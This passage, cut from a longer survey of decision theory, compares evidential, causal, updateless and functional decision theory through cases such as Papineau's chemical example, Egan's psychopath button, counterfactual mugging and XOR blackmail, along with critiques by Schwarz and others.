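EDT yields a ten-point difference from the same four cancer risks because, as with Jeffrey's smoker, its weights depend on the act. The chemical's weight is 0.267 for smoking and 0.126 for not smoking.

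Papineau accepts that the ten-point difference is real. He points out that smoking would be a good predictor of cancer even if a gene caused both. An insurer who wanted to know how likely the woman was to develop cancer, and could observe only whether she smoked, would be right to use 28.7% or 18.8%. But Papineau claims that these figures are no guide to choice, because a rational choice has to causally affect the chance of the result.

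Someone who defends one-boxing outright will not grant that last step, since it is what the two sides disagree about. Papineau acknowledges that he has assumed that agents have reason to act to the extent that the chance of a result causally depends on what they do. His argument is about the order of explanation, and it is aimed at philosophers, including Fernandes, who explain causation in terms of choice. He finds a version of this idea in remarks by Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward, who suggest that actions vary with their results in a special way that constitutes causation. Papineau replies that actions are correlated with results in the same way as other events. If we look only at correlations that remain when other causes are held fixed, this is because we already want to know what the action would cause. The argument counts against agency theories of causation, but it gives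 a committed one-boxer no new reason to take both boxes.

### Why actions are not generally interventions

The 2025 article is more directly relevant to Glymour and Meek's suggestion that causalists regard a decision as an intervention. Papineau agrees that if an act were an intervention, its simple correlation with a result would measure its influence on that result. This is why randomised experiments work, provided that the randomisation doesn't disturb anything else. For example, being assigned a drug at random might make patients anxious, and the anxiety might interfere with a mechanism that normally protects them. But Papineau denies that people's actions are generally interventions.

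His example is again a parent choosing a school, but this time both the school's funding and the household's wealth affect exam results. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of wealthy children do well at expensive schools and 70% at ordinary ones, while the figures for poorer children are 50% and 40%. Expensive schools then raise the chance of doing well by ten percentage points in both groups. If 80% of pupils at expensive schools are wealthy, compared with 20% at ordinary schools, the proportions who do well are 74% and 46%, a difference of 28 points. The parent makes a real choice, but the correlation between such choices and exam results is much larger than the school's effect.

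However, the school example is a weaker objection to EDT than the chemical one. A parent who knows her own wealth can take it into account, but the woman with the cigarette can't detect the factor behind the correlation. Papineau needs cases like hers to show that EDT gives bad advice. The school example shows only that ordinary choices have causes that also affect their results.

One could reply on Glymour and Meek's behalf that choices with such causes aren't genuine. Stern describes a two-boxer who says this, and who thinks an agent should ignore the possibility that she isn't intervening and choose "only for [her] intervening self". This would exclude a great many decisions. Schwarz (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, observes that a robot whose program fully determines its behaviour still faces decisions, and that many people study decision theory to build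 such robots. Conversely, a random electrical disturbance in someone's muscles could count as an intervention in the technical sense, although it isn't something she does.

On Papineau's own view, the woman can accept that the chemical affects whether she smokes and still ask how smoking and cancer would be correlated if it didn't. She therefore doesn't have to believe anything false about her freedom. Papineau treats talk of an intervention as just a technical way of describing the correlation that remains when the other causes of the result are held fixed. She can calculate that correlation only if she already has beliefs about what those causes are.

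## Evidential decision theory after Papineau's paper

Papineau averages an act's effect over the possible hidden causes, weighting each by how probable the agent thinks it is before she acts, so she never treats her own act as evidence about her genes. In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan published cases in which ignoring such evidence seems to be a mistake.

### The psychopath button

*Egan and Agents* discusses a case in which Paul can press a button that kills every psychopath. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but would rather live in a world with them than die. He is confident that only a psychopath would press such a button.

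Suppose Paul assigns a utility of 0 to refraining, 10 to killing the psychopaths and surviving, and −100 to dying. He thinks there is a 2% chance that he is a psychopath, but a 95% chance given that he presses. CDT uses the 2% figure, so the expected utility of pressing is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8, and Paul should press. EDT uses the 95% figure, so the expected utility of pressing is 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 100 = −94.5, and he should refrain. Under Papineau's rule, as under CDT, Paul should press, because averaged over his present beliefs, pressing adds only two percentage points to his chance of dying.

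Egan thought that pressing the button would be irrational, and Dohrn found in informal polls that philosophers without training in decision theory agreed. Smoking is harmless on Fisher's hypothesis, whatever the smoker's genes, but pressing the button kills Paul if he is a psychopath. Pressing would therefore give Paul information about what pressing would cause. Causalists had compared evidentialists to ostriches, and Dohrn thinks the comparison fits a causalist who ignores this information.

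The medical cases had favoured CDT, but Egan described a case in which EDT gives the intuitive answer and CDT does not. In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood found Egan's examples compelling enough to design a new theory around them, but kept it as close to CDT as he could.

Some causalists, including James Joyce, hold that an agent should decide only after taking in all her evidence, including evidence from her own inclinations. As Paul leans towards pressing, he becomes more worried that he is a psychopath. If we also assume a 1% chance that he is a psychopath given that he refrains, the two acts come out equal on this view when he is about 8.6% confident that he will press. But most people think pressing is clearly worse.

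Arif Ahmed defended EDT at book length in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, cite the book for dilemmas in which EDT does better than CDT, and they work through a version of the appointment with Death that raises similar concerns to Ahmed's. Death perfectly predicts which city the man will choose and will be there. For $1 the man can buy a truly random coin, which Death can't predict, and use it to pick the city. He values his life at $1,000,000, and the coin raises his chance of surviving from zero to 50%, so under EDT he should buy it.

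CDT treats Death's location as independent of the man's choice. If he thinks there is a 60% chance that Death will be in Damascus, then under CDT he has a 60% chance of surviving in Aleppo, although he knows that Death will be waiting wherever he goes. Whatever his probabilities, one of the two cities seems to offer at least a 50% chance of survival, so under CDT he should save the dollar rather than buy the coin. But people who buy the coin survive more often, because Death can't predict them. Their success is harder to explain away than the wealth of one-boxers, who find a fuller box waiting for them.

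### Whether causation explains rational choice

These arguments rely on cases, whereas Papineau's 2025 argument concerns the order of explanation. He thinks that causal facts come first and give agents their reasons. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, recommend the opposite order. On their view, A causes B, roughly, if it would be rational for someone who wanted B to do A to get it, other things being equal.

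Price and Liu's main example comes from the philosopher Michael Dummett. For months, a man finds that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett argued in 1954 that it would be rational to keep saying it, even though the sender sealed the envelope earlier. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for each "Click!", which makes this a Newcomb problem. Whether or not the envelope contains a bill, he saves tuppence by keeping quiet.

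A causalist will say that paying is pointless, because the word has no effect on what the sender did. Price and Liu ask how she knows that it has no effect. If she relies on a general principle, such as the principle that causes never come after their effects, she has to explain why a rational agent should respect it when those who ignore it reliably have no bills. If she relies on the judgement that paying would be irrational, she has used a verdict about choice to settle the causal facts, and she can't then use those facts to defend the verdict.

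Papineau is open to the first challenge, because he defines causation without mentioning choice and simply assumes that agents have reason to act on it. But Price and Liu must also explain why Fisher's smoker may smoke if the agent in Newcomb's problem should take one box.

They answer by asking who would do better over a long series of cases. They hold that people who quit smoking to lower their cancer risk would have the gene as often as smokers do, so the quitters would get cancer as often and lose the pleasure of smoking. One-boxers, by contrast, do get rich. The same test supports Papineau's verdict about the addictive chemical, since people who decide to smoke get cancer no more often than people who decide not to.

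It is hard to know in advance how such a series would turn out. We expect people who quit for their health to have the gene as often as everyone else because we hold the causal belief that the gene doesn't influence who quits for that reason. Price and Liu require the prediction not to depend on disputed causal claims. A prediction based on a controlled trial could meet that requirement, but an agent who has to choose now may have only her causal beliefs to rely on.

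Price and Liu also compare causation with chance. David Lewis held that someone who knows the chance of an event should normally be confident in it to that degree. An exception is when a reliable crystal ball shows her a fair coin landing tails, in which case she should bet on tails. Price and Liu liken the two-boxer to someone who sees this and still accepts an even bet on heads. The comparison is not quite fair to causalists, because a bet on heads loses money given how the coin will land, whereas taking both boxes gains an extra $1,000 given what is in them.

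### How far EDT can imitate CDT

Huttegger tries to reconcile evidential and causal decision theory by improving the tickle defence. In Skyrms's model of deliberation, the correlation between act and state fades only as the agent becomes certain what she will do, so she can get stuck before deciding. In Huttegger's model, it fades as she learns about her own motives, even while she is undecided.

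Suppose that at first she thinks the million is 90% likely given one-boxing and 10% likely given two-boxing. EDT values the acts at $900,000 and $101,000, so she leans towards one-boxing. But as she reflects, the two probabilities move closer together, and once they differ by less than 0.001, two-boxing has the higher expected utility. From almost any starting point in Huttegger's model, she ends up certain that she will take both boxes.

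Huttegger's conclusion about Newcomb's problem depends on the agent acting with what he calls integrity, which means that only her beliefs, desires and accepted decision rule determine her choice. The woman in Papineau's chemical case doesn't meet this condition, because the chemical can make her smoke against her own decision. So even if Huttegger is right about Newcomb's problem, EDT and CDT still disagree in the case Papineau used. Huttegger adds that this case also raises some difficulty for CDT, since an agent who follows it may choose correctly while believing that something other than her reasons is affecting what she does.

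Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that EDT has trouble even in ordinary situations unrelated to Newcomb's problem. In these situations, the best act has no influence on the outcome the agent wants.

For example, someone with a cold can take a remedy or do nothing. If she does nothing, the cold takes its course and she has an 80% chance of recovering within a week. The remedy would reduce that chance to 60%. It is natural to reason that doing nothing won't affect her recovery and the remedy would make it less likely, so she should do nothing.

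EDT has difficulty representing the first step. In evidential terms, an act A makes no difference to an outcome E if P(E | A) = P(E). But P(E) is itself an average over what she might do:

P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A) + P(not-A) × P(E | not-A)

If she is equally likely to take the remedy or not, her overall chance of recovery is 70%, so doing nothing seems to raise it by ten points, to 80%. An average can equal its highest term only if all the terms with nonzero weight are equal. So, in evidential terms, an act that makes no difference to E can never be a better way to get E than every alternative. Conditioning on a common cause doesn't help, because the same arithmetic applies both among people who have the cause and among those who lack it. CDT avoids the problem because it can use the 80% as a baseline that doesn't depend on how likely she is to take the remedy.

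EDT still gives the right advice here, since 80% is better than 60%. Vassend argues that a theory of rational choice should also capture the reasoning that leads to the advice, especially as people often lack precise probabilities and have to rely on such reasoning. An evidentialist can answer that the woman only needs to compare the two acts with each other, not with P(E). Papineau's average effect also compares doing something with not doing it, and by that measure too, declining the remedy improves her chance of recovery by 20 percentage points. Vassend's argument is therefore stronger against EDT as an account of how people reason than as a guide to what they should do.

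### Updateless decision theory

EDT and CDT both tell an agent to take account of her observations before comparing her options. In 2009, writers on the website LessWrong began to question this.

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes an honest and accurate predictor, Omega, who tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. She hears about the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails.

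Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But once she knows that the coin landed tails, EDT conditions on that as well as on her act. It then values paying at −$100 and refusing at $0, so it recommends refusing, as does CDT. As LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out, followers of both theories would have seen the value of agreeing to pay if Omega had asked them before the toss.

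Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed what became updateless decision theory (UDT), on which an agent follows the policy that looked best before she made her present observations. Dai imagines the agent as a program that receives an input and has to choose an output. For each possible output, the program works out what would happen in every possible world, including those the input rules out, if it returned that output for that input. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility.

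Dai applies this to Nesov's case by giving the program $100 to start with. If it pays when asked, it ends up with $0 in one branch and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it has $100 in both. The difference is Nesov's $4,950. The program still counts the $10,100 after the coin toss has ruled it out.

An updateless agent can still learn from experience. In another of Dai's examples, the program predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls. Its best policy is to put the probability of red at 1/2 for the first draw and, if that ball is red, at 4/9 for the second, as ordinary updating would require. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) describes a later version of the theory, in which the program first chooses the best complete plan for all possible inputs and then looks up what the plan requires for the input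 it has received.

The value of a policy depends on which situations the agent originally thought she might face. Commenters on Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay Omega. If the agent is sure to meet one of the two, and the chance of meeting the second is p, paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better only if p is below about 33%. A critic can also ask why someone who now knows which situation she is in should care what would have been best on average. Dai's calculation shows what an agent would want to commit herself to, but it takes a further argument to show that she should act as if she had made the commitment.

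### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give such arguments for functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts it. Levinstein and Soares (2020) defended FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in *The Journal of Philosophy*. A draft of that paper describes FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory.

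In Yudkowsky and Soares's notation, where V is utility, E is expected value and "do" marks an intervention, the three theories maximise different quantities:

- EDT: E(V | act = a)
- CDT: E(V | do(act = a))
- FDT: E(V | do(output of the decision procedure = a))

The third quantity relies on what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Two calculators will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other, because both compute the same sum. In their view, a good predictor's forecast is related to the agent's choice in a similar way. When an FDT agent in Newcomb's problem imagines taking both boxes, she also imagines that the predictor foresaw it. She therefore gives the two acts the same values as EDT does, and takes one box.

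In the smoking case FDT recommends smoking, as CDT does. Whether the agent has the gene, or in Yudkowsky and Soares's version a lesion in an artery, doesn't depend on a prediction of anyone's reasoning, so she treats her chance of having it as the same whether or not she smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless advise philosophers to abandon the example. It requires an agent who is unsure of her own desires, and in a population that followed EDT nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation to mislead anyone.

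Neither complaint applies to Papineau's chemical case. The woman knows what she wants. Even if everyone decided not to smoke, the chemical would still make some of the people who have it smoke, so smoking would be evidence of cancer. If we apply FDT by setting the output of her decision procedure, we compare deciding to smoke with deciding not to, and her risk of cancer is the same either way. She should then decide to smoke if she would enjoy it, as Papineau thought.

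Yudkowsky and Soares replace the smoking case with XOR blackmail. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of these holds:

- she has no termites and will pay on receiving the letter;
- she has termites and will not pay.

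Once she has received the letter, she can't have termites given that she pays, and she must have them given that she refuses. Under EDT, paying is therefore worth −$1,000 and refusing −$1,000,000, so she should pay. Under CDT and FDT, she should refuse, because paying doesn't affect whether she has termites. The tickle defence can't help EDT here, because the correlation remains even if she knows her own mind perfectly.

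The correlation arises in the same way as in Papineau's heart-attack example, because the letter is a common effect of the termites and the predictor's forecast. Suppose the chance of termites was 10% before the letter came. A policy of paying then costs $100,900 on average (0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000), and a policy of refusing costs $100,000. An evidentialist who chose her policy before seeing the letter would therefore refuse.

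This also makes Price and Liu's test ambiguous. Among people who receive the letter, those who pay are far better off, but among everyone who might have received it, those who would refuse are better off by $900 on average.

| | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Smoking with a common cause | Abstain, unless the tickle defence works | Smoke | Smoke |
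| XOR blackmail, after the letter | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

Choosing policies in advance would change EDT's answers in the last two rows. It would not help the woman with the chemical, because she hasn't observed anything that misleads her. If her option is to smoke, rather than to decide to smoke, the spurious correlation is there from the start.

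FDT therefore doesn't support the principle Papineau found self-evident in 2001, that an agent should do whatever makes the results she wants most probable. Yudkowsky and Soares think EDT takes too many correlations into account and CDT too few. Their agent needs to know which correlations reflect subjunctive dependence. They admit that nobody has a satisfactory method for finding this out, whereas researchers have methods for inferring causes. They mention that an evidential version of FDT might be possible if someone could define probabilities conditional on false statements of logic. They cite Egan and Ahmed but not Papineau, and Dai's post doesn't mention him either, so these texts give no evidence that his paper influenced them.

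### Success and rationality

FDT's most disputed recommendations are for agents who can already see what the predictor has done. In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in one box if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the other when she sees both boxes full. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 even when she can see the million, whereas EDT and CDT both recommend taking everything.

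Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, agrees that people who take one box usually end up with $1 million and people who take both usually end up with $1,000. He still thinks it is rational to take both, because this guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong to measure the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how well it turns out for the agent.

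The drawback of their standard is clearest in another of their examples. A blackmailer runs a program that will do $1,000,000 worth of damage to the agent unless she pays $1,000, but runs it only if the blackmailer predicts that she will pay. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly predicts that 0.09% of people who would refuse will pay. A policy of refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, which is less than $1,000. So under FDT, the agent should refuse even if the blackmailer has made this mistake about her, and she has received the letter and knows that refusing will cost her $1,000,000.

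Yudkowsky and Soares accept this result. They argue that if it is rational to commit oneself to a policy beforehand, it is also rational to act as though one had. They add that agents who predictably refuse blackmail will seldom face it, and that most people who would take both transparent boxes never see a full one. They answer the complaint that such problems reward irrationality by arguing that the predictor responds only to what an agent will do, not to how she reaches her decision. They call problems of this kind fair and know of none in which FDT does worse than its rivals, but they have no precise definition of fairness.

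Schwarz accepts that one-boxers end up richer, so his objection doesn't depend on whether the problems are fair. The disagreement is about whether to judge a choice by its results in the agent's actual situation or by how well people disposed to make it do across all the situations they might have faced. MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, observed that many people in the online rationalist community took FDT very seriously while academic decision theorists did not. FDT's defenders were still answering critics in August 2025, when *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* appeared on LessWrong.
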